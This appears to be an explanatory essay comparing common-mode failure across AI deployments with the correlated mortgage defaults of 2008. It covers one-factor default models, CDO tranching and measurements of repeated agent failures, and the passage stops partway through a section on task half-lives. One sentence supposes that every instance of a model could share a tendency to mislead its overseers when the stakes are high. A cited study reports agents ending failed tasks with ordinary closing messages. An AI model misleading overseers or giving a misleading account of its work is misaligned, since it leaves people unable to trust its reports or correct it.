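# Common-mode failure across AI deployments compared with the 2008 fall in US house prices

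## Independent failures, common causes and the claim to be tested

Common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate units fail. Engineers use the term for backup systems that stop working at the same moment as the systems they back up. In 2007 and 2008, American mortgages defaulted together as house prices fell across the country. Banks had bundled these mortgages by the thousand, reasoning that a few defaults would hardly matter in so large a pool. Companies and public bodies now use AI models for many unrelated jobs, from writing software to screening job applicants. If these systems fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons, the harm stays scattered and fairly predictable, but if they can fail together, the mortgage pools are a worrying precedent.

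Those who reject the precedent have an argument with three steps:

1. Mortgage pools failed together because one shock, the fall in house prices, hit all the loans.
2. AI failures arise task by task. A model misreads a contract because of something in that contract, and another model misroutes a parcel because of something in the address.
3. So a buyer or a society with many AI deployments is diversified in a way that holders of mortgage securities were not.

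A deployment is one use of an AI model in a product, firm or task. A bank's fraud filter is one deployment, and the bank's customer chatbot is another.

Step 1 is a simplification, because careless lending and generous credit ratings also did damage, but its main claim is sound. *Temporal Correlation of Defaults in Subprime Securitization* (Hillebrand, Sengupta and Xu, 2010) compares changes in a house-price index with the delinquency rate of loans to borrowers with poor credit. Delinquencies fell while prices were rising and increased once prices dropped.

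The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is ambiguous. "Task by task" may describe where failures appear or what causes them. Mortgage defaults also appeared loan by loan, with each household missing its own payments, often for its own reason, such as a lost job or a higher interest rate, yet the loans were not independent. The conclusion follows only if AI failures have separate causes, and the fact that they appear in separate places does not establish that.

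The conclusion has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, AI failures are independent, so a large enough number of deployments makes a bad overall outcome nearly impossible. In the weak form, AI failures are only less correlated than mortgage defaults were. The weak form is easier to believe but less reassuring than it sounds, because even slight dependence among many deployments makes the worst outcomes much more likely.

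### Private causes and shared causes

An idiosyncratic failure has a cause that affects only one loan, task or deployment, so it gives no information about the others. For example, a borrower falls ill, or a scanner smudges one invoice and the model reads the wrong total. A common factor is a variable on which many outcomes depend, such as national house prices. The Basel Committee (2005), in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, based the capital rules for the world's banks on this distinction. The Committee reasoned that in a portfolio of many small loans, the risks specific to each loan tend to cancel out, and only the risks that affect many borrowers still matter for the total loss.

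Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, show why independence matters with an example of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, both bonds default 1% of the time. Adding a third unrelated bond lowers the chance that all three default to 0.1%, which explains much of the appeal of pooling. But if the defaults of the two bonds always coincide, both default 10% of the time, and the second bond adds no protection.

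Suppose the owner of a cellar that floods easily installs two electric pumps, the second in case the first breaks, and plugs both into the same circuit. Then a storm floods the cellar and cuts the power. Both pumps stop just when the owner needs them, and buying them from different manufacturers would not have helped. The single circuit is a shared defect, meaning a fault present in many units from the start, whether or not it has yet caused a failure. Testing each pump on a dry day would not reveal it. The power cut is the trigger, the event that makes the shared defect cause failures in many units at about the same time.

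Knight and Leveson showed that independently developed versions of the same program can still fail together, although engineers had hoped that using separate teams would prevent this. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies their result to panels of language models that check proposed actions, since validators with different instructions may still share the biases of their model family. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the original experiment with AI authors. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages between them, wrote 48 programs to the original specification, and the programs showed substantial common-mode failure.

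Many AI deployments do not even have separate authors. A model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, and a developer can run thousands of copies, or instances, with the same weights at once. Many products also draw on the same foundation model, a large general model that other firms build on. Reliance by many decision-makers on one model, or on models with shared components, is called an algorithmic monoculture. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, it makes errors systemic that would otherwise have been idiosyncratic. If that is right, step 2 of the argument fails for at least some AI errors. A little mathematics helps to describe how many, and how badly it fails.

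### What averaging removes

Let N outcomes each have variance s², which measures how widely an outcome scatters around its mean, and let every pair of outcomes have correlation r. The variance of their average is

(1 − r)s²/N + r s²

This can be derived by counting terms. The variance of the sum contains a term s² for each of the N units and a term r s² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different units. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average. The single-unit terms then come to s²/N, which vanishes as N grows. But each new unit forms pairs with every unit already in the pool, so the number of pairs grows almost as fast as N², and the pair terms still come to nearly r s² when N is large.

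Each task's outcome is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so s² equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance of failure. The failure correlation, r, measures how much more often two tasks fail together than they would if they were independent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if r is only 0.06, the failure rate across a million tasks varies about as much as it would across 17 independent ones, because its variance cannot fall below r s², or about s²/17.

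Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the same formula to language models that trade in a market. They call the part of the variance that shrinks with averaging "diversifiable" and the part that stays the "floor". In one experiment they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the behaviour that a straightforward response to mispricing did not explain. The variance of this unexplained behaviour was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010, so diversification could not remove about half of it. The formula applies to other uses, such as hospital records, but these figures come from simulated trades and would not.

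### A model with one common factor

Variance describes ordinary scatter. Anyone who depends on thousands of AI tasks has more reason to worry about the rare very bad year, and that calls for the whole distribution. The standard tool in banking comes from Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*. It gives each unit i a hidden score:

Xᵢ = √ρ · Y + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

Y is the common factor, shared by every unit, and Zᵢ is a factor specific to unit i. Y and every Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ sets how much a unit's score depends on the common factor, from not at all at 0 to entirely at 1. A unit fails when its score falls below a threshold c, chosen so that each unit fails with probability p.

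In Vasicek's version, the score stands for the value of a borrower's assets, and the borrower defaults when the assets are worth less than the debt. Hillebrand and colleagues adapt it to mortgages by treating the change in the price of a borrower's house as the change in the national index plus a local deviation. If the sum is too low when the cheap introductory rate runs out, the borrower cannot refinance and defaults. Here ρ is the share of the variation in house prices that comes from the index. A lender who spreads loans over many towns averages out the local deviations but is still exposed to the index.

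The same algebra can describe AI tasks as well as loans. The score might stand for how well the model performs a task, Zᵢ for what is unusual about that task's input, and Y for anything that affects all the tasks at once, such as an update to the underlying model.

Once one fixes Y, only the separate Zᵢ remain uncertain. Failures are then independent again, each with probability

p(Y) = Φ[(c − √ρ · Y) / √(1 − ρ)]

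where Φ gives the chance that a standard normal draw falls below the value in brackets. In a large pool the share of failures settles very close to p(Y). At that point size has done all it can do, and the remaining uncertainty is uncertainty about Y. Vasicek attaches a condition: a few large units must not dominate the pool. That matters for AI, where one deployment may handle a hobbyist's recipes and another the claims of a national insurer. A plain count of deployments can overstate diversification even when the failures are independent.

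If 10,000 tasks a year each have a 5% chance of failure, the average is 500 failures whatever the correlation. Under independence the standard deviation is about 22 tasks, so the worst year in 1,000 has about 567 failures, or 5.7%. With ρ at 0.2, the threshold c is still −1.645, and in the worst year in 1,000 the common factor is −3.09. The formula then gives Φ[(−1.645 + 0.447 × 3.09)/0.894], which is about 38%, or some 3,800 failures.

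The following table shows the share of tasks that fail for several values of ρ, calculated with the same formula. A "worst year in 100" is a year with a failure share that only 1 year in 100 exceeds.

| Latent correlation ρ | Median year | Worst year in 10 | Worst year in 100 | Worst year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 11% |
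| 0.15 | 3.7% | 10.6% | 21% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 3.3% | 11.5% | 25% | 38% |

The one-in-1,000 standard comes from the Basel Committee's bank regulations, which set capital so that a bank's losses should exceed it on average once in a thousand years. The Committee also fixed ρ at 0.15 for home mortgages and let it range between 0.12 and 0.24 for large firms. The example's 0.2 is within the range for large firms, but it is still a convention. In *Benchmarking asset correlations*, Hamerle, Liebig and Rösch compared a Basel assumption of 20% with a large database of actual defaults and found a correlation an order of magnitude smaller, which is why the table includes a row at 0.02. Even at that correlation, the worst year in 1,000 has nearly twice as many failures as it would if failures were independent.

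In the median year, 3.3% of tasks fail in the correlated pool, compared with 5% in the independent one. At a ρ of 0.2, roughly two years in three fall below the 5% average, and rare years with very high failure rates raise the average to that level. So a buyer who compared two sets of AI products over a few calm years could easily prefer the more dangerous set.

A better test, at least in principle, is to check whether the share of failures in a large pool fluctuates from year to year. *Dynamic Loan Losses Estimation and Implications* (2015) explains that this share converges to a constant if the failures are independent, so fluctuation reveals correlation. Banks have decades of default data for such a test, but AI models change so often that it would be hard to assemble a comparable record of the same models doing the same work.

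The calculation also assumes that the common factor follows a bell curve. Hillebrand and colleagues note that finance researchers have tried several alternatives. A bell curve may be the wrong shape for AI, because a faulty update to a model either goes out or does not, which looks more like a switch than a drifting index. The 38% is best read as an illustration of how quickly the tail grows, not as a forecast.

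### Latent correlation and failure correlation

The 0.2 in the example is a latent correlation. It relates the hidden scores, which nobody observes. What people can observe is whether a task failed, yes or no, and the correlation between those outcomes is the failure correlation. Coval and colleagues define it for two identical units as

r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where q is the chance that both fail. At 0 the units fail together only as often as chance dictates, and at 1 they always fail together.

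The two measures give very different numbers for the same dependence. With p at 5% and a latent correlation of 0.2, two given tasks both fail about 0.52% of the time, against 0.25% under independence, so the failure correlation is about 0.06. In 1,000 paired trials, that means about five joint failures instead of the two or three expected by chance. Most testers would put that difference down to luck, although the same dependence produced 3,800 failures out of 10,000.

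Vasicek gives an example with rarer failures and a stronger common factor, in which each loan has a 1% chance of default and the latent correlation is 0.4. The failure correlation is still below 0.08, but a lender who wants to survive all but one outcome in 1,000 needs enough capital to cover 11.0 standard deviations of loss. If losses followed a normal distribution, 3.1 would be enough.

Confusing failure correlation with latent correlation can also understate the risk. Suppose p is 5% and someone observes a failure correlation of 0.2 between AI tasks, then enters it in the formula as ρ. The formula would give a failure rate of 38% in the worst year in 1,000. But a failure correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.5, at which more than three quarters of the tasks would fail. Converting between the two requires the failure probability and a model of the hidden scores.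 In corporate lending, asset values cannot be observed directly, so *Inferring Default Correlation from Equity Return Correlation* works from share prices. AI tasks have no share prices, so evidence about AI has to start from observed errors.

### Five questions

In the model's terms, step 2 of the argument is the claim that ρ is zero for AI tasks, or so small that it hardly matters. Whether that is true depends on several things that people often treat as one.

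House prices could be a common factor because nearly every mortgage was exposed to them. If thousands of products run on a few foundation models, those models could be one too, but only for failures that come from the models themselves rather than from how each firm uses them.

Models from different makers may share errors. Ross and colleagues split the unexplained behaviour of their trading agents into a part common to all agents, a part common to a model family and a part specific to one agent. Mixing families removes the family part from the correlation between agents of different families, but not the part common to all agents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, which is some evidence that this common part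 exists in practice. A buyer who measures diversity by counting suppliers may therefore overestimate it.

Instances of a model with the same weights would share its dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold. An error spoils one piece of work, but a tendency to mislead the people in charge whenever the stakes are high enough would be present in every instance, including those that had not yet faced such stakes.

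The resemblance to 2008 requires a trigger that sets off a shared defect in many deployments within a short time. The two pumps ran without trouble on one circuit until the storm. A shared defect that causes scattered failures over ten years is expensive, but people have time to find and repair it.

The one-factor model gives the number of failures, but not how much harm they cause or whether the losses would grow. If somebody notices 3,800 spoiled tasks and redoes them, they might be only a week's nuisance. In finance, borrowed money and forced sales can multiply an initial loss. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, argue from a game-theoretic model that AI would amplify such weaknesses, through common data and speed among other things, and make financial crises faster and more severe. A bad translation or a wrongly rejected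 job application doesn't trigger forced sales, so losses outside finance would have to grow in some other way.

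## The fall in American house prices as a common shock to mortgages

A fall in house prices leads to defaults when households run into financial trouble, because they can no longer pay off the mortgage by selling or refinancing. The fall does not raise anyone's mortgage bill, and most people who owe more than their house is worth keep paying.

### How lost equity leads to default

Suppose a couple buys a house for $200,000 with $10,000 of savings and a $190,000 loan. Two years later one of them loses a job and they can no longer afford the payments. If the house has gained 10% in value, they can sell it for $220,000, pay the agent's 6% commission, repay the lender in full and keep nearly $17,000. If it has lost 10%, a sale brings in about $169,000 after commission, and they would have to find another $21,000 to clear the debt. Refinancing wouldn't help, because few lenders will advance $190,000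 against a house worth $180,000. The lender eventually forecloses, taking the house and selling it. Even at an unchanged price the couple would be $2,000 short, so buyers with small deposits needed prices to rise.

Equity is the value of a house minus the debt on it, and in the bad case the couple's equity is negative. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) explain in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that foreclosure is often the only possible outcome for owners with negative equity who lose a job or suffer a similar blow. Some owners whose debt far exceeds the value of the house also choose to default.

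A default of this kind has both a private cause, the lost job, and a common one, the fall in house prices across the country. House prices determined whether a borrower who lost a job sold the house or went into foreclosure. A list of the reasons borrowers gave would have made the defaults look far more independent than they were.

The relationship between equity and default is also far from linear. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues estimated it in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, using Massachusetts property records that go back to the early 1990s. Extra equity greatly reduced the risk of foreclosure for owners whose equity was below about 25% of their original mortgage, but made little difference above that level. A modest fall in prices can therefore raise the risk of foreclosure for many owners with small deposits at the same time, while having little effect on owners with larger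 deposits.

A rival explanation is that the design of the loans caused the defaults. Many subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) had a fixed rate for two years and then a higher one, and in their mortgage version of the one-factor model, Hillebrand and colleagues assume that default happens when the rate changes. The timing in the data does not fit this very well. Foote and colleagues show that the rate on such loans made in January 2005 jumped from 7.5% to 11.4% two years later, with no matching jump in missed payments. Loans made in January 2007 had no rate increase, because market rates had dropped by the time they were due to reset, yet they performed worst of the three groups compared. Among all borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% still had their original monthly payment when they first fell behind. House prices can still be the common factor, but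 refinancing seems to have mattered mainly as a way out for households already in difficulty.

### Regional pools and a national fall

The firms that built mortgage pools knew that housing markets can crash. In Massachusetts, according to Gerardi and colleagues, prices fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992, enough to wipe out the equity of some buyers who had put down a fifth of the price. A lender with all its loans in Boston would have suffered badly, but a pool with loans from every part of the country would have had only a small share of its money there. For this reason, banks, mortgage insurers and the builders of mortgage securities all relied on spreading loans geographically.

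The case for geographic diversification was partly right, but the benefit shrank when investors most needed it. In *Geographic Dependence and Diversification in House Price Returns*, Heinen and Kim (2018) studied monthly price changes across American metropolitan areas and found that the housing market switches between two states. The correlation between areas is about 11% in one state and about 38% in the other. By the variance formula for averages, spreading money over many equally volatile areas removes about two thirds of the standard deviation at the lower correlation, but less than two fifths at the higher one.

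Heinen and Kim link the high-correlation state mainly to periods when borrowers' debts are shrinking relative to house values, as happened from 2007, and to a lesser extent to rising mortgage rates. In four metropolitan areas of California and Nevada, they found that price falls tended to coincide more than price rises did. They note that Cotter, Gabriel and Roll reached a compatible result, that the influence of nationwide factors on local prices varies over time. Heinen and Kim's estimates use the part of each monthly price change that the area's recent trend does not predict, so they may understate how closely prices moved together over several years. They do show that correlations measured in calm years are a poor guide to correlations in a crash.

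House prices began to fall nationally in 2006, two years before the banking panic usually used to date the crisis. The S&P/Case-Shiller index for 20 cities was still rising in the first half of that year and was falling by the end of the third quarter, but investors could not see this until around the end of the year because the index is published with a lag. The Case-Shiller national index fell by roughly a quarter between 2006 and early 2012. The cost of insuring subprime securities rated BBB, a fairly low grade, did not move in 2006. It started to climb in the first quarter of 2007, and the wider financial crisis followed that August.

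Many subprime pools were also vulnerable because, as Coval and colleagues point out, they contained loans from similar places and from the same period. The period matters because an owner who bought in 1998 had gained equity from years of rising prices, while one who bought in early 2006 had little equity beyond the deposit. A pool of 2006 loans could therefore be spread across forty states and still consist of borrowers who all had little equity to absorb a fall in prices.

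### From pools to AAA bonds

Pooling risky loans does not by itself produce safe bonds, so banks also divided each pool into claims of different priority, called tranches. A junior tranche takes the first losses, and a senior tranche loses money only once the tranches below it have nothing left.

In Coval and colleagues' example, two bonds each have a 10% chance of default. Suppose each bond pays $1 or nothing, and a bank sells two $1 claims on the pair. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, which happens 19% of the time if the defaults are independent. The senior claim fails only if both default, which happens 1% of the time. If the two bonds always default together, the senior claim's risk rises to 10%, so it is no safer than either bond.

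Banks could then repeat the procedure. If they combine two of the risky junior claims, from separate pairs of bonds, and divide the pool into senior and junior claims again, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time, provided that all four bonds are independent. That makes it safer than any of the original bonds, even though it is built from riskier claims. If the four bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time. Securities that pool other debts in this way are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. According to figures from the rating agency Moody's, which Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

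Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to find out what happens when the assumed correlation is wrong. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and returned half its face value if it defaulted. They set the default correlation at 20% within a pool and at zero between pools. In each pool, a junior claim absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle claim the next 6% and a senior claim the rest. Based on historical default rates, the senior claim was rated AAA, the top rating, and the middle claim BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

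They then put the 40 middle claims into a new pool and divided it at the same points. This time both the senior and middle claims were rated AAA, so 94% of a pool of barely investment-grade claims received the highest rating. The table shows what ratings the claims would deserve if the true correlation within each original pool were higher than 20%.

| Claim | 20% (assumed) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
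| Senior claim on an original pool | AAA | A+ | BBB− | BB |
| Middle claim on an original pool | BBB− | BB− | B+ | B+ |
| Senior claim on the pool of middle claims | AAA | AAA | AAA | AA+ |
| Middle claim on the pool of middle claims | AAA | B+ | C | CC |

At a correlation of 40%, the middle claim on the second pool falls from AAA to well below investment grade. At 60%, it loses a quarter of its expected payoff. The claim is just as sensitive to errors in the default rate. If each bond's chance of default is 7.5% instead of 5%, its rating drops to BBB−, and at 10% it loses half its expected payoff. The senior claim on an original pool also loses its rating as the correlation rises, but it loses little of its expected value.

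The senior claim on the second pool holds up almost perfectly in the table, but this is a misleading guide to 2007. Coval and colleagues kept the correlation between pools at zero in every column, so the 40 pools still ran into trouble separately, whereas a nationwide fall in house prices hits all 40 together.

Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on less than 10% of the AAA bonds made directly from private mortgage pools in 2006. In a typical subprime pool, lower-ranking claims absorbed losses of up to at least 20% of the pool's value before the AAA holders lost anything. If foreclosure sales recovered half of each loan, 40% of borrowers could lose their homes before losses reached the AAA bonds. By contrast, about 90% of the AAA tranches of CDOs that banks had built from the lower-ranking claims suffered losses.

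Part of the reason is that the banks' mortgage analysts and CDO analysts worked separately. The mortgage analysts modelled individual loans, so they could estimate how a 10% fall in house prices would affect every borrower's equity, even though no such fall had occurred in recent years. The CDO analysts looked at past market data, including the price of insuring BBB-rated claims against default, and saw that those claims had rarely got into trouble at the same time. The data included no national fall in house prices, so they could hardly have shown anything else. At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts published work showing that even a small fall in prices would wipe out BBB-rated subprime claims, while the bank was issuing and buying CDOs made of them.

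### A known risk with a low probability

In August 2005 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five paths for house prices. Foote and colleagues reproduce their figures:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Unnamed | Up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
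| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood that the loans depended on house prices. They estimated that losses would be double those in the base case if prices merely stayed flat, much as the couple with the $10,000 deposit would be in trouble even without a fall. In the meltdown scenario, lenders would foreclose on about a third of the loans. By 2012 the forecast loss for deals consisting largely of such loans was about 22%. This was worse than the loss in the meltdown scenario, but prices had also fallen further than that scenario assumed, so the analysts' estimate of how losses depended on prices was roughly right.

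The probabilities look worse. They give an expected loss of about 6%. Losses of up to 6% had been normal for earlier subprime deals, and even the lower-ranking claims had stayed profitable. One bad outcome cannot prove that 5% was the wrong number, since events with a 5% chance do happen. Still, the analysts had reasons to worry at the time. American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004, yet the base case assumed growth of 5% a year, not adjusted for inflation, and the two most favourable scenarios assumed 8% or more. The worst case was a cumulative fall of only about 14%. But academic economists openly disagreed about whether houses were overpriced, so the banks were not alone in failing to see the fall coming.

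An investor might also have misread the 5%. It was the chance of a single national fall in house prices, and it applied to every deal that Lehman's table could have described. Buying twenty such deals did not spread that risk, because the same fall would damage all twenty.

Some rating models made no allowance for a fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a conference call in March 2007, in which staff of the rating agency Fitch said their model assumed steadily rising house prices. They said the model would begin to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. In that case, the damage might reach AA or AAA claims.

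### Falling prices or careless lending

This account has so far attributed the defaults to falling prices. One objection is that lenders had also become reckless, and that bad loans fail regardless of prices.

Lending did become riskier. Gerardi and colleagues report that loans with high leverage, meaning debts of at least 90% of the house's value or a second loan on top of the first, grew from about 10% of new subprime loans in 2000 to over half in 2006. Loans that combined high leverage with incomplete proof of income or assets grew from almost none in 2001 to nearly 20% by the end of 2006.

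To see how much this mattered, they fitted a statistical model to loans made between 1999 and 2004 and applied it to loans made in 2005 and 2006. The model predicted that 4.55% of the newer loans would default within a year, but 9.28% did. A model fitted to the newer loans predicted a default rate of 9.30% for the older ones, but the actual rate was 4.60%. If these models are right, the older loans would have done just as badly in the later conditions, and the change in the type of loan explains very little of the rise in defaults.

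That conclusion needs care, because the harm from high leverage depends on house prices. Highly leveraged loans from 2002 defaulted about as often as other loans from that year, since rising prices protected their borrowers. Highly leveraged loans from 2006 did much worse than the rest. A model fitted to the boom years would therefore show leverage as a minor risk and understate how much looser lending contributed to the later defaults. Because leverage and falling prices acted together, it is hard to divide the defaults into a share caused by each.

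Gerardi and colleagues also estimated how many Massachusetts foreclosures an analyst with data up to 2004 would have predicted if the analyst had known how house prices would move. A model fitted to purchases from 2000 to 2004 accounted for about 85% of foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime buyers of 2004, and about 63% among those of 2005. A hidden decline in lending standards could explain the shortfall, but so could an error in the shape of the model's curve relating lost equity to foreclosure. Gerardi and colleagues say that no research had yet separated the two explanations.

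Mortgages reported at exactly 80% of the house's value defaulted more often than those slightly above or below 80%. Gerardi and colleagues suspect that many borrowers in the 80% group had taken out second loans that did not appear in investors' data. In the terms used for the two pumps, thin equity was a shared defect, some of it apparently hidden from investors, and the fall in prices was the trigger.

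Lending may also have helped to push prices up. Coval and colleagues think that investors' demand for highly rated claims made borrowing cheaper, which fed the housing bubble. Foote and colleagues put expectations first. In their account, people believed that prices would keep rising, so borrowers wanted bigger loans and investors were happy to fund them. They point out that most of the supposedly new lending practices were old. Lenders had offered loans with little proof of income since the 1980s, and in the late 1960s the average deposit on government-backed loans to veterans was around 2%.

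That history is a good argument against the idea that a new kind of loan created the boom, but a weaker one against lending as a cause. An old type of loan can have new effects when lenders make far more of it, and Coval and colleagues put subprime lending at about $97 billion in 1996 and $600 billion in 2006. Foote and colleagues accept that securitisation, the practice of turning loans into tradable securities, may have allowed more speculation than a simpler financial system could have sustained. They also admit that economists cannot explain why the bubble began when it did.

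Statistical studies have not settled how far lending inflated house prices. According to Heinen and Kim's survey of the research, Glaeser, Gottlieb and Gyourko found little support for the idea that easy credit drove prices, while Duca, Muellbauer and Murphy found that the size of loan available to first-time buyers was crucial to both the boom and the bust. The fall in prices is still a good explanation of why so many loans failed together. Gerardi and colleagues take no side on whether lending inflated prices, but they assume that no single firm thought its own actions could move the market. Each firm could then treat house prices as outside its control, even if the firms together were changing them.

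### What an AI counterpart would need

In an AI counterpart to the mortgage crisis, the common factor would not have to cause each failure by itself. Suppose that thousands of firms use AI models to process invoices, and that each model occasionally misreads an unusual invoice for reasons peculiar to that invoice. A second model, the same one at every firm, catches nearly all the mistakes. If an update makes this checking model worse, the unusual invoices are still unrelated to one another, but the mistakes now get through at every firm. The checking model corresponds to rising house prices, which had allowed borrowers who lost their jobs to sell their homes instead of defaulting.

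The deployments would also need to have little margin to absorb losses. Owners with plenty of equity got through the same price fall that ruined their neighbours, and a firm that can absorb a bad month of invoices could do the same. The common factor would have to move far enough to exhaust that margin, and faster than people could repair the damage. House prices fell over years, but a borrower who had bought with almost no deposit in 2006 could not go back and put down more.

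The failures would come as a surprise only if the available record covered just good conditions, as the CDO analysts' data did. People would also have to have relied on the failures being independent for the surprise to cause much harm, for example by keeping only enough staff to fix the usual number of mistakes.

Lehman's analysts knew that house prices were the variable to worry about and could look up more than a century of price history, which gave them an advantage over anyone who tries to draw up the same kind of table for AI.

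## The case that AI failures are independent

A supporter of the independence claim could reply that nobody can draw up such a table for AI because there is no common variable to put in it. No single price affects both a translated leaflet and a software repair in the way that house prices affected every mortgage.

### What separates one failure from another

Some of the independence between failures comes from chance. A language model draws each token, a word or part of a word, from a set of probabilities, so two runs on the same request can produce different text. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect in coding agents, which are models that do programming jobs in many steps using tools such as a file editor. They collected 60,000 runs on 500 real software problems, with ten runs of each setup. The share of problems a setup solved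 differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies. Runs differed even at the setting that should in theory remove all randomness, partly because of rounding in the computation.

Deployments also differ in their inputs, the software around them and the people who check their results. A hospital's model might read referral letters, for example, while a haulier's reads delivery notes. If a model gets 5% of its tasks wrong and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes, only 0.5% of tasks end with an uncaught mistake. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) credit human review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

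AI failures are also less likely to coincide because many AI tasks are short. A mortgage from 2006 could stay exposed to house prices for decades, while an AI task may last ten minutes. Once someone has checked and printed a leaflet written by a model, a later fault in the model cannot affect it. When failures happen on different dates, people have a chance to notice a pattern, and a firm can then withdraw the faulty model, whereas no lender could stop house prices from falling.

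This is a good case against treating AI tasks as if they were mortgages, but it relies heavily on the checks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 79,853 failed attempts at office tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. In about 85% of them, the agent finished with a normal closing message and no further question for the customer. Reviewers who read only that message would have little reason to object, whichever firm they worked for. Some finished tasks also remain a risk for a long time, since software that an AI agent writes this year may run for another ten years with its flaws still in it.

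### Whether a second attempt is a fresh draw

The argument from chance assumes that failures arise independently on each run, and researchers can test this assumption. If it is true, an agent that has just failed a task should be about as likely to succeed when it retries that task as when it tries any other.

Researchers use two measures for this. The first, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts, they are

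pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

and researchers average them over all the tasks in a test. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts. If every task has the same 60% chance, five attempts will produce at least one success on 99% of tasks and five successes on only 8%. If the agent instead always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both measures equal 60%, and further attempts change nothing.

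Real agents fall between these extremes. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of problems on a single attempt. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 99% of them at least once in five attempts and 10% all five times. It actually solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% all five times. These figures imply that when Devstral-2 failed a problem once, it also failed four further attempts about 65% of the time.

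Li and colleagues have the most detailed data. They gave 18 models 507 office tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Another AI model played the customer and could word its replies differently each time, so the attempts varied in context as well as in the agent's own randomness. The last column of the table gives the chance that a task fails again after one failure, estimated from their published standard errors.

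| Model | Average success | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks always solved | Chance of failing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 91% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 70% |

If each model's runs were independent and equally likely to fail on every task, the values in the last column would be between 34% and 43%. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but about 70% of Astra's failed attempts were on tasks it never solved, compared with about 14% of Kimi-K3's. The failure correlation between two attempts at the same task is roughly 0.85 for Astra and 0.47 for Kimi-K3.

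Faulty tests cause some repeated failures. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. After the repairs, average success on one task rose from 5% to 80%, and no task remained unsolved. Faulty tests cannot explain most of Astra's 147 unsolved tasks, though. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147.

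*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a run of failures does not prove that a task is impossible for an agent. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that the models often failed to repeat their successes. Chance therefore plays a part in AI failures, but a large part of the cause persists from one attempt to the next.

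*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern in data from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on software tasks and times human professionals on the same tasks. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and their odds of success had depended only on the agent and the task's length.

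### Ord's constant failure rate

METR's data also inspired a simple model in which independence has a central role. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and each agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time:

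S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human would need and h is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Under the formula, an agent reaches 80% success only on tasks up to about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the task lengths for 80% and 50% success were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

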